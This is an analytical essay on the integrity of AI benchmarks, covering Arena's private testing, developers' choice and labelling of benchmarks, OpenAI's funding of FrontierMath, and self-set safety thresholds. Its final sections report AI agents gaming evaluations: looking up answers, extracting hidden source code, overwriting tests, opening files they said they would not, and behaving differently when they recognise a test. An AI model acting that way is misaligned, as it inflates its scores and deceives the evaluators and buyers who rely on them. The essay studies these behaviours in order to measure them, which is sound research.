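These differences matter if past requests help a developer to do well on future ones. Visitors repeat themselves more than one might expect. Among the requests that reached Cohere's models, 7.3% of those from December 2024 came up again word for word in January 2025. To estimate what such data are worth, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model for the same number of steps, with different shares of Arena conversations in the mix. They then tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from the Arena. A language model, GPT-4o, compared each reply with one from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and picked the better:

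| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, a relative gain of 112%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human votes, so the result is not evidence about scores on the Arena. Singh and colleagues had chosen it because its rankings match the Arena's with a correlation of 98.6%. But a correlation found among models that weren't tuned for the test may not hold once developers start tuning for it, which is another example of Goodhart's law. LMArena is right that the experiment does not show a 112% gain on the Arena, and how much a developer would gain there is still unknown.

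Singh and colleagues take the flat MMLU scores as a sign that the training taught the model to suit the Arena without making it better in general. That goes too far, because MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions, and the model could have become more useful in conversation, for the Arena's visitors and for everyone else, without answering more of them correctly.

### Removed models and unwritten rules

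Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 models had practically stopped appearing in battles, while the Arena's public code listed only 47 as retired. LMArena did not contest these numbers and promised to mark retired models clearly. Open models were retired more often (88% to 89%) than proprietary ones (80%).

A retired model keeps the rating it earned on older requests, even as the mix of requests changes. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025, so a model that is strong in Russian but was retired early would now have too low a rating. Singh and colleagues simulated four models facing a changing mix of tasks, and retiring one halfway through reordered the whole ranking. They made up the win probabilities, so the simulation shows that such a distortion is possible but not how large it was on the Arena.

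The two sides also disagreed about whether the Arena had told everyone the rules. Singh and colleagues wrote of an "unstated policy" that let selected companies test many variants. LMArena pointed out that it had published its policy on unreleased models on 1 March 2024. In the same reply it promised that a future version would "explicitly state" that every provider may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing one did not make this clear. A company in regular contact with the organisers would have learned this more easily than a university laboratory, and Singh and colleagues saw no private models from academic groups.

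LMArena says that any provider could ask for private tests and that it ran nine for Cohere from January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues say that Cohere had never tested privately before its experiments for the paper. Cohere's case therefore shows that a company that knew about private testing could get it, but not which other companies knew.

### New rules and new owners

The organisers have since renamed the site Arena and changed several of the disputed practices. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026, last updated 30 April), a privately tested model's score is preliminary until the model has collected enough fresh votes after its release. A company may put a model on the leaderboard up to two weeks before the public can use it elsewhere, but must confirm in writing that it will release the same model. If the company releases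 a different one, Arena removes the score until it can test the public version. This rule addresses what happened with Maverick. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models and reweights votes so that showing some models more often does not bias the ratings.

Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further than these rules do, by publishing the score of every private variant and limiting how many a provider could test at once, with a suggested maximum of three. Arena still allows multiple variants, shares the results only with the provider and lets it withdraw an unreleased model during testing. Readers can therefore see that a score is preliminary, but not whether it was the best of two variants or the best of 27. Reweighting also does not fix the unequal access to data, because Arena still shares conversations with the companies whose unreleased models it tests.

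Meanwhile the academic project has become a business. It incorporated in April 2025 (The Next Web, 2026), the same month as the Maverick episode. In May it raised $100 million at a reported valuation of $600 million (PYMNTS, *Chatbot Arena Raises $100 Million for Platform That Compares AI Models*, 2025). In September it began selling evaluations to AI developers and other companies. LMArena (2026) announced in January that it had raised another $150 million at a valuation of $1.7 billion, that its annualised sales had passed $30 million, and that it worked with OpenAI, Google and xAI. By June its annualised revenue had reached $100 million, and it has since raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (UA.News, *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*).

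Cadena 3's *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones* quotes the company describing itself as a neutral third party. But some of its income now comes from the developers it ranks, which gives it a reason to avoid rules they would dislike, such as publishing every private score. Nothing in the dispute shows that a customer has bought a higher rank, and most of the practices that Singh and colleagues criticised began before the company had anything to sell. The researchers suggest that these practices may have grown out of a series of small concessions that a few overworked organisers made to large providers. If so, developers gained some control over which results the public sees without anyone planning it.

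## Who writes, pays for and chooses the tests?

The disputed practices at the Arena gave some companies an advantage on a test that somebody else ran. A company has more influence if it writes the test, pays for it, or decides which results the public hears about. It can use that influence without publishing a false number. Suppose two equally good models take the same 20 tests and luck decides which one leads on each. Each company can then accurately report that its model leads on about ten benchmarks.

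### The benchmarks in launch announcements

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) records every benchmark that 11 developers mentioned when they announced new models in 2025. Seven of the developers are American or European, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and four are Chinese, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Together they released 139 models and mentioned 231 benchmarks, although 27 of the releases mentioned none.

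The developers' choices overlapped very little. Of the benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) were each used by only one developer, and 89 (38.5%) appeared in a single release. AIME 2025, a set of problems from the mathematics competition described earlier, was the most popular and appeared in 46.8% of the announcements. The tenth most popular appeared in only 24.5%. A buyer who compares two announcements may therefore find few tests in common.

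Some of this is innocent, because the releases include models that produce images, audio or video, and an algebra test isn't useful for evaluating a video model. The 63.2% figure therefore overstates how far companies avoid comparison. We don't know by how much, because Baack and colleagues do not report how much the choices overlap among models of the same type.

The labels developers give the tests are harder to excuse. LiveCodeBench is a programming test, but only 53.7% of the announcements presented it that way. DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai have listed it under "reasoning", and xAI moved it from "Coding" to "Cost-efficient Intelligence". Companies use GPQA Diamond, the Western developers' favourite, to advertise general knowledge and reasoning, although nine in ten of its questions are about chemistry or physics. Its creators wanted very hard questions for experiments on how people can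 supervise an AI system whose answers they cannot easily check.

### Who writes the benchmarks

Baack and colleagues also looked up where the benchmarks' authors worked:

| Benchmarks highlighted in 2025 | Authors in industry | Authors in academia |
|---|---|---|
| All developers, all benchmarks | 43.9% | 39.0% |
| All developers, benchmarks published in 2025 | 49.3% | 33.0% |
| Western developers, all benchmarks | 52.3% | 38.2% |
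| Western developers, benchmarks published in 2025 | 64.5% | 27.9% |
| Chinese developers, all benchmarks | 42.6% | 42.8% |
| Chinese developers, benchmarks published in 2025 | 46.2% | 45.4% |

Baack and colleagues read the higher figures for 2025 as a sign that industry is taking over from universities. That may be true, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. A benchmark published in 2025 enters the data only if a developer highlighted it by the end of that year. A company can highlight its own test on the day it publishes it, while a university test needs time to become known. The newest benchmarks in the sample would therefore come disproportionately from industry even if nothing had changed. They acknowledge that one year of data cannot show trends over time.

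The table also counts authors, not benchmarks, so a single paper with hundreds of authors can change the percentages a lot. And "industry" includes companies that don't build the models being compared. Counting the benchmarks that a developer wholly or partly created and then used on its own models measures self-examination more directly. There were 36, about 16% of the total, and OpenAI highlighted ten that it had made itself. Just over half of the 36 dated from 2025, but this figure has the same bias towards new tests.

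The study has other limits. One author assigned the benchmarks to categories, though the others reviewed the assignments. Bohacek used to work for Google DeepMind, one of the developers in the study, and the paper discloses this. The data cover only public announcements, but developers also publish results in model cards, the technical documents that accompany a release, and presumably run many more tests that they never publish.

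A developer can influence a benchmark without writing or paying for it. MMMU and MMLU-Pro, two popular tests of general knowledge, were created to measure progress towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that can do most of what people can do. Their definition of AGI comes from a scale of "levels of AGI" proposed by researchers at Google DeepMind. One level requires a system to match at least the 90th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Baack and colleagues object that the scale leaves unclear who these adults are and how many tasks would be enough. A good score on either test can therefore be mistaken for progress towards a goal that an AI developer's own researchers defined, even though nobody has shown that the test measures such progress.

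Baack and colleagues also argue that criticism of a benchmark hardly affects its popularity. Their example is Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted the answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. More than 60% of the announcements that mentioned the exam came after this report. But the exam was released only that January, so a good share of the mentions would have come in the second half of the year anyway. Chemistry, biology and medicine together make up only about 18% of the exam. If the rest of the answers are sound, about 5% of all the answers are faulty, and a developer could reasonably keep using it.

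### FrontierMath and its owner

OpenAI owns much of FrontierMath and is one of the developers the benchmark ranks. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch approached several possible funders before it reached an agreement with OpenAI, which supplied money and technical expertise. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 problems. It has access to them and their solutions, except the solutions to a set of 50 that Epoch was still finalising when it wrote the piece. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

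Epoch announced FrontierMath in November 2024 without naming OpenAI as its funder, because the contract required OpenAI's permission and Epoch had not yet received it. OpenAI gave permission shortly before it announced o3 on 20 December. That day Epoch added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not explain who owned the problems or had the solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI's marketing for o3 showed a FrontierMath score of 25.2%, compared with a previous best of 2.0%.

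Those details emerged in January 2025, after a post on the discussion site LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known who was paying. They had signed confidentiality agreements and followed strict rules against leaks, and the post suggests that most had expected the questions to stay with Epoch. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch replied that the contract had barred it from disclosing the source of the money or OpenAI's access to the data. He called the lack of openness a mistake and said that Epoch should have negotiated harder. Epoch later said that the contract did allow it to tell contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work, but that it had told only some of them. OpenAI's terms therefore only partly explain why many of the mathematicians did not know.

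Besiroglu also mentioned a held-out set that would allow an independent check, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, had written that his team was still developing it. Nobody outside OpenAI had confirmed the 25.2% figure when OpenAI advertised it. Glazer personally believed the score was legitimate but said Epoch could not vouch for it.

OpenAI denied having used the FrontierMath problems to improve its models. A summary of the dispute by bruce, a user of the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes Nat McAleese of OpenAI as saying that the company did not use FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". He said that OpenAI downloaded the problems long after it had fixed the training data, and looked at o3's results only after choosing the final version of the model. This denial covers more than the verbal agreement not to train on the problems. If it is accurate, OpenAI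 also did not use the scores to choose between designs for o1 and o3, a possibility that had worried several people on LessWrong. But outsiders cannot check the denial, and it does not cover later models.

Crouse reports in *OpenAI's o3* that when Epoch ran its own tests, o3 came third among the models Epoch listed, behind one that scored between 15% and 19%. A different version of the model, more computing time or a different selection of problems could each explain the gap between this result and OpenAI's 25.2%, so the gap isn't evidence of cheating, though it looks bad for OpenAI.

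Epoch promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they start work, and to disclose both publicly. On its page for the current benchmark, Epoch states that OpenAI paid for the work and has exclusive access to part of it. OpenAI later commissioned harder problems from Epoch.

### Errors in four problems out of ten

Epoch AI announced in a notice dated 11 May 2026, in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of FrontierMath's problems, and that it believed most of the flags were right. A month later, Epoch released a corrected version. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, it corrected 135 of the original 350 problems and removed another 12, which together make up 42%.

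If a fatal error means that a correct solution earns no mark, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about two-thirds on the old version. For a year and a half, people had been comparing models on a test with far more mistakes than anyone had reported. Keeping the problems private protected them from contamination, but it probably also made the mistakes harder to find, because mathematicians who might have noticed a wrong answer couldn't see the problems. Epoch would have needed OpenAI's permission to show them.

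The correction also happens to test for cheating. A model that had memorised the old answer key would keep giving the old wrong answers and lose marks when Epoch corrected them. *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, by backlist, reports that scores rose across the board and the rankings stayed broadly similar. This is only weak evidence that none of the retested models had learned the key, because Epoch had retested just a selection of models at that point, and a developer could have trained on the problems without the final answers.

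The FrontierMath case partly meets the definition of capture. OpenAI controlled who could see the test and, for several weeks, whether the public could know it was involved. It did not control which models Epoch tested or what results Epoch published, and Epoch announced the errors itself. In Carpenter and Moss's terms, this looks like weak capture at most, because a hard mathematics test whose sponsor had privileged access was probably still more useful to the public than no test.

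### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

Companies have the most control over tests of whether their own models are dangerous. Baack and colleagues found no benchmark in the 2025 announcements that addressed bias, potential harms or security, such as resistance to hidden instructions in a web page. This finding is slightly overstated, because their categories include two health benchmarks that partly concern the safety of medical advice. Developers usually put safety results in model cards, which fewer people read than the announcements.

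Some developers have also written policies that set thresholds for dangerous abilities and describe what the company will do if a model reaches them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is one of the best known. Anthropic writes the thresholds, decides whether a model has reached them and can revise the policy. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite built around published risk reports and a roadmap of safety work. It also dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

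Anthropic's reason was that if one developer stops while others carry on, the less careful ones set the pace and the world may end up less safe. This is a serious argument, because a pledge that makes sense if everyone follows it can be pointless or harmful for a company acting alone. Anthropic also made the change publicly, which is better than leaving a strict rule in place and ignoring it.

Still, the change affects what a company must do after a test result, which is something capture can influence. Anthropic used to be committed to an expensive response if its safeguards were found inadequate, but now that commitment also depends on a condition about its lead over rivals. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic changed the rule because it had learned the rule was unwise or because it found the rule inconvenient, since either would have led to the same revision. A regulator might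 also relax a rule, but not one that it had to follow itself.

### Safety scores that rise with ability

A company can also make itself look safer by choosing safety tests on which its models improve simply as they become more capable. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) gave each of dozens of models a general capability score based on its results on ordinary benchmarks, then checked how closely results on safety benchmarks followed that score. Many followed it closely, including results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. Results on tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, mostly did not.

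"Safetywashing" means presenting a gain in general ability as a gain in safety. If a safety score goes up whenever a model gets bigger, a company can report progress on safety without doing any safety work. A model that repeats fewer falsehoods is still safer in that respect, whatever caused the improvement. But a regulator can't tell from the score whether the company's safety team achieved anything, or whether the model has become safer in ways that don't come with greater ability.

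The finding is based on models from 2024, and the closest thing to a later test is Desai and colleagues' comparison of 48 benchmarks. They found that scores on BBQ, a bias test, track reasoning scores, which supports the finding. But they also found that tests of refusal and over-refusal rank models in nearly opposite orders, so scores on both cannot rise with general ability. Each safety test therefore has to be checked separately to see whether its score is just a capability score under another name. A company that wanted to avoid suspicion could publish the score's correlation with capability along with the score.

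### Harm without a culprit

Branford and Kraft think that looking for wrongdoers misses most of the problem. They call the FrontierMath and Llama 4 cases warning signals, but their main argument doesn't depend on either. It relies on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young's idea of structural injustice, in which people suffer because many others follow ordinary, accepted rules, even if nobody intends the result.

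Applied to AI, the argument is roughly that researchers need good scores on well-known benchmarks to win recognition, so they work on whatever raises those scores. A few rich institutions create the most influential benchmarks and can best afford the computing power to top them. Work that no popular benchmark measures, such as building systems for languages with little digital text, gets less attention. People who speak those languages then get worse systems, even though benchmark scores present those systems as accurate. This can happen even if everyone involved acts reasonably.

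The evidence is strongest on what the tests contain. Branford and Kraft cite an earlier study, co-written by Kraft, which found that several of 20 question-answering benchmarks had a disproportionate number of questions about men or Western places. Training data are expensive to collect and clean, so a company has less reason to buy better data about South Asia if a benchmark has few questions about the region and its score would change little.

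Branford and Kraft describe the effects as four of Young's "faces of oppression". Exploitation is the transfer of benefits from many researchers' work to the companies best placed to profit from it. Marginalisation keeps some researchers out, and powerlessness means others can take part but can't change the terms. Cultural imperialism makes one group's standards look like everyone's. Branford and Kraft expect people to dispute the word "oppression", and it does seem strong for a well-paid engineer who would rather work on something else. It better fits the data workers they mention, who write and label test items for low and unstable pay. Their causal argument about languages and regions can be right whether or not "oppression" is the right word.

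They answer two objections. The first is that nobody controls the field, because anyone can publish a benchmark. They reply that publishing a test does not make others use it, and that a new one usually has to fit existing interests to get noticed. The second is that advanced research is expensive, so poorer laboratories will inevitably fall behind. They call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, because benchmarks have already defined "advanced" as the kind of work that needs the most money.

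### Could the powerful companies change it?

Branford and Kraft class the harm from benchmarking as an avoidable injustice, because the large AI companies know about it and have the capacity to act. The category comes from the philosopher Maeve McKeown, who uses it for cases where powerful agents could change the system but don't, such as homelessness, which rich states have the means to end. She distinguishes it from pure structural injustice, which no one could readily prevent, and from deliberate injustice, where powerful agents keep the system going for their own gain.

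This is the part of the argument most open to doubt, because the companies may be able to change the system only by acting together. A rich state can house its people whatever its neighbours do, but a company that stops advertising a flattering benchmark may lose publicity to a rival that continues. Anthropic gave the same reasoning for dropping its pledge to pause.

Some changes would put very little burden on a company acting alone, though. OpenAI could have let Epoch name its sponsor from the first day, and xAI could keep describing its coding test as a test of coding. Competition did not force either company to do otherwise. "Avoidable" fits these cases much better than the neglect of whole languages, which a company could fix only by spending a lot on something its rivals could ignore.

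Baack and colleagues found that nearly two-thirds of the benchmarks in developers' announcements were mentioned by only one developer. If a few dominant benchmarks forced everyone to compete on the same terms, the announcements should mostly mention the same tests. The largest companies seem to have a good deal of freedom to choose their own tests. University researchers who need to publish may have much less, but the study doesn't cover them. The data therefore fit the claim that powerful developers have more say than others, but not the claim that one standard binds the whole field.

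### Expertise, money and rivalry

A simpler explanation for industry's large role is that companies have the money and the people. More than 60 mathematicians contributed to FrontierMath. A LessWrong commenter estimated that it cost $400,000 to $2 million, based on Epoch's job advertisements and guesses about how many problems it paid for. Few universities could spend that on one test. Epoch had looked elsewhere for funding before it accepted OpenAI's money, and without that money the benchmark may have been smaller or never built. Company researchers also know which tasks current models do poorly on, which helps them write tests.

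This explains why companies write and fund so many tests, but it doesn't explain the secrecy or the shifting labels. A sponsor can pay for a benchmark without getting exclusive access to the solutions. A company may also get involved because of its expertise and gain influence as a result.

Companies have withdrawn support from tests that flattered them, which is better evidence against a strong form of capture. OpenAI, for example, did so publicly with both SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro. Rivalry may have played a part, but rivalry can also help expose flawed tests. Singh and colleagues' complaint about the Arena came largely from Cohere, a competitor with the expertise to notice a problem and a motive to report it. Rivalry is a weaker check when all the leading developers benefit from the same flaw. If a safety test rewards general ability, for instance, a company whose own scores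 have risen for that reason gains no lead by pointing it out.

AIME, the most popular benchmark of 2025, also came from outside the AI industry. It is a competition for school students, and its organisers had no reason to favour one AI company over another. Developers could still choose whether to report their scores, and those that did presumably considered them favourable.

If companies write tests to suit themselves, rather than mainly because they have the expertise, their models should rank higher on their own tests than on similar ones by other people. Baack and colleagues identified 36 benchmarks that researchers could use for this comparison. Their dataset records which benchmarks each announcement mentioned but not the scores, so researchers would have to collect those separately. Where a company had published results only for its own models, they would also have to test its rivals'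 models.

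## What happens when the model itself games the test?

Even if a developer keeps the test questions out of its training data and lets others choose the benchmarks, it can still publish an inflated score, because the model may find a shortcut during the test. Getting the score or reward without doing the intended task is called reward hacking. A model that can only write text has few chances to do this. An agent, a model that uses tools and works through a task in many steps, has more, because it can search the web, run programs and open files that may contain the answer.

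In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, written for the US standards agency NIST, Hamin and Edelman describe several cases of models cheating. Agents taking SWE-bench Verified found information about later code changes by searching the projects' version history. Scale AI, a testing company, caught models looking up benchmark answers online. When the company blocked Hugging Face, a site that hosts many benchmarks, the models' performance fell by about 15%.

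Researchers usually call this cheating, but the word describes only what the model did, not why. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 leading models multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. In 72% of the reward-hacking episodes, the model gave an explicit rationale for the shortcut in its written reasoning. Thaman, quoted in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), takes this as a sign that models often treat an exploit as legitimate problem-solving.

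A score can also mislead when the model breaks no rules. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asks an agent to discover an efficient procedure for sorting numbers. The best possible design, which uses 60 comparisons, is public knowledge, and the task mentions it. The agent wrote out the published design and got full marks, which shows that it could recall the answer but not that it could have discovered it.

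Shao and colleagues measure such errors by subtracting a task's score without the shortcut from its score with it. The difference was between 0.45 and 1.00 in the cases where they could make this comparison. Those cases cover only some of the runs they examined, so the figures show how large the error can be in a single case but can't be used to estimate how much benchmarks overstate ability on average.

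### How training rewards a shortcut

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, a checker marks each result, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeed more common. In coding and mathematics, the checker can be a program, which makes it easy to mark huge numbers of attempts. But a program that checks only the result gives the same reward to a real solution and a shortcut that passes.

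A simplified version of this training shows what can follow. The developer keeps the attempts that pass and trains the model to imitate them. Suppose that honest work passes 30% of the time, that a shortcut passes 90% of the time, and that the model at first takes the shortcut in one attempt out of 100. If x is the share of attempts that use the shortcut, its share among the passing attempts, and so in the next round, is

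x′ = 0.9x / (0.9x + 0.3(1 − x))

Even if nobody at the company intends it, each round triples the odds that the model takes a shortcut. After five rounds, the model takes it in 71% of attempts. The pass rate has risen from 31% to 73%, although attempts without the shortcut still pass only 30% of the time.

These numbers overstate the shift towards shortcuts, because real training also improves honest work and developers repair loopholes when they notice them. The tripling occurs because the shortcut passes 90% of the time and honest work passes 30%. If both passed equally often, training would favour neither, so the pressure towards shortcuts is greatest on tasks that the model finds hard.

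Models can also game direct rewards for good behaviour. *CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites a training run in which Anthropic added a reward for honesty. The agents learned to earn it with excessive disclaimers, and Anthropic undid the run.

Many benchmarks use the same kind of automatic checker as the training, so they test the kind of work where models have had the most practice at satisfying a checker. METR's latest time-horizon update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also includes tasks that call for judgement. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). That result suggests caution about reading progress on checkable tasks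 as progress on everything else. It does not show that the models' coding scores came from shortcuts, since designing an evaluation is a different skill from programming.

### Three time horizons for one model

In June 2026 METR tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes half the time. METR used over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, as Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness. In one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimate turned out to depend on how METR counted such runs:

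| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

The first figure puts the model roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, and the last equals nearly seven weeks of full-time work.

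An invented example shows what each rule assumes. Say a model completes 40 of 100 tasks honestly, fails 30 honestly and cheats on the other 30. What a buyer wants to know is how many it would have completed if it could not cheat:

share completed = (40 + 30q) / 100

where q is the share of the 30 cheated tasks that it would have managed anyway. Counting cheating as failure sets q at 0 and gives 40%. Counting it as success sets q at 1 and gives 70%. Discarding the runs gives 40 out of 70, or 57%, which amounts to assuming that the model would have done as well on those 30 tasks as on the rest. That is too generous if it cheats mainly when a task is hard.

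A time horizon magnifies these differences because METR has few very long tasks and must extrapolate beyond them. Discarding the cheating runs left it with no data for several informative long tasks, so the interval for the 71-hour figure extends past five years of full-time work. The 270-hour figure lies far outside the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Even the 11.3-hour figure depends on METR having caught the cheating, since any case it missed counts as a success. METR therefore called none of the three figures a robust measurement.

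METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks. METR based this conclusion on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied and on the long-term trend in AI. This approach is reasonable, but an estimate based on the trend is least useful when a model departs from it, and outside tests matter most in those cases.

### Two attempts to measure cheating

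Cheating can distort other scores, so it seems natural to measure it too. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*, released CheatBench in September 2026. It covers ten categories, including mathematics, creative writing and software engineering. Most of its tasks include a reason to expect honest work and a planted clue that leads to the answer. In one, an agent competes to identify a photograph's location from visual clues, but the image's metadata points to a file with the coordinates. The agent may notice the pointer, but trying to read the file counts as cheating.

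The overall cheating rate is the average of the scores in the ten categories, one of which, sycophancy, measures how far a model shifts its forecasts towards the user's views rather than how often it cheats. Among nine agents, the overall rate ranged from 11% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for xAI's Grok 4.7. Opus 5.5 never cheated in five categories but cheated in 62% of the mathematics runs.

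Some of the tasks put agents under unusual pressure because honest work cannot succeed, though the agent has no way of knowing this at the start. In a jigsaw-counting task, the checker rejects the correct count and accepts only a planted number. In the drawing contest, every valid entry stays in sixth place. Such tasks are useful for learning what a model does when it gets stuck, but they are a poor guide to how often it would cheat in ordinary use. Several categories also have only 10 or 20 runs per model, so a measured rate of 50% has a standard error of 11 to 16 percentage points.

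The second attempt is the Frontier Hazard Tracker, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. It has 17 benchmarks, one of which measures reward hacking in 25 scenarios. Gray Swan (2026) says it pays for its public evaluations itself, keeps full editorial control and has a published policy on conflicts of interest. It also runs private evaluations for AI developers, and its sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, offers them findings "rigorous enough to cite in your model card". So the company earns money from some of the developers it ranks, as the Arena does.

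Gray Swan developed another 12 of the benchmarks with Nvidia, which makes open-weight models as well as chips. The partnership does not seem to have helped Nvidia's models, which were among the worst for reward hacking according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. However, the reward hacking benchmark was not one of the 12.

Four models appear in the published results of both projects. For GPT-6 Astra, Gray Swan's announcement gives only the range into which five OpenAI and Anthropic models fell:

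| Model | CheatBench | Frontier Hazard Tracker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 4.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47% | 0.7% to 9.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75% | 62.8% |
| Grok 4.7 | 78% | 50.9% |

Grok does worse than Gemini on CheatBench and better on the tracker, but the three-point gap on CheatBench could easily be chance, so this reversal alone proves little. OpenAI's results differ much more between the two tests. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports that OpenAI's models took the first four places on the tracker, ahead of Opus 5.5. On CheatBench, GPT-6 Astra cheated about four times as often as Opus 5.5, and GPT-6 Sol more than six times as often. Some of the OpenAI models on the tracker were newer versions, which may cheat less, but GPT-6 Astra was in both tests and scored 47% on CheatBench and under 10% on the tracker.

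### What a cheating rate leaves out

The wording of the instructions could account for much of that gap. CheatBench mostly leaves the expectation of honest work implicit, on the grounds that employers do not list every forbidden act either. Phan and colleagues also tried adding one sentence that told the agent to solve the problem itself and submit its own work:

| Model | Original instructions | With the added sentence |
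|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 36.7% | 22.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.0% | 16.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 47.4% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 74.9% | 79.6% |

The sentence reverses the order of the first three models. Neither column is the true rate. The second is more relevant to a company that gives its agents careful written rules, and the first to one whose staff type hurried requests. The rate also depends on the harness. Muse Spark 1.3, Meta's model, went from 42% with Meta's own software to 97% with a general-purpose harness.

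Evaluators also count different things as cheating. One audit of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, found that models had searched for published solutions or overwritten tests in 16 of 464 successful runs (3.4%). For similar exercises, *Every Model Cheats* (2026) also counts failed attempts and any search that shows an intention to find the answer. The UK government's AI Security Institute counts any shortcut that goes outside a task's scope or breaks its rules. In 475 runs per model, it found rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. That difference is too small to separate the two models, even though GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate METR had detected in a public model.

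Cheating rates therefore have the same weakness as the scores they are supposed to correct. Like "bias", "cheating" may cover several different things, such as reading a file left within reach or ignoring an explicit ban. Phan and colleagues concede that a low score shows only that an agent did not take the opportunities they had planned. But Opus 5.5 does far better than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash on both tests, and a buyer can rely on a large difference like that more safely than on an exact percentage or rank.

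### When a model recognises a test

Any test of behaviour assumes that the model would act the same way outside the test, but a model that recognises a test may behave differently. This recognition is called evaluation awareness. If a model breaks the rules in 20% of ordinary tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises three tests out of four, a benchmark would report a rule-breaking rate of 5%. Nobody could correct that figure without knowing how often the model had recognised the test, which its written reasoning may not reveal.

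CheatBench found that agents cheated more often in runs where they wrote that they suspected a test of their honesty or a planted trap (74.6%) than in other runs (62.3%). Claude Opus 5 even wrote that it should not look at a colleague's protein designs, then opened the file in its next command.

An agent is likely to mention a trap only after it has found the clue, and an agent that never finds the clue has less opportunity to cheat, so the figures don't show that suspicion makes models cheat more. A fair comparison would include only runs in which the agent found the clue. The figures also don't measure how models behave when they recognise a test without writing that they do. They are still evidence against the idea that a model will reliably behave well when it says it suspects a test.

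OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks. Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as OpenAI's Sol model. Realistic tasks like these are a better guide than an obvious puzzle, but OpenAI still lists evaluation awareness as a limit on what its alignment results can show.

METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour partly reassuring, because OpenAI had been able to detect it and had reported it. If later models showed much less misbehaviour, METR might worry more, because they could have become either better behaved or harder to catch. A falling rate on a cheating benchmark is ambiguous in the same way, particularly once developers start competing on it.

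### Who answers for the score?

A developer may never have told its model to cheat, but whether that excuses the score depends partly on how much control developers have over the behaviour. The studies disagree about whether cheating increases with capability. Hamin and Edelman cite an experiment with impossible tasks in which more capable models generally cheated more, and Phan and colleagues found less cheating in two older models on matched tasks. CyberScoop reports that the AI Security Institute saw no link with capability and suspected that developers' training techniques were responsible.

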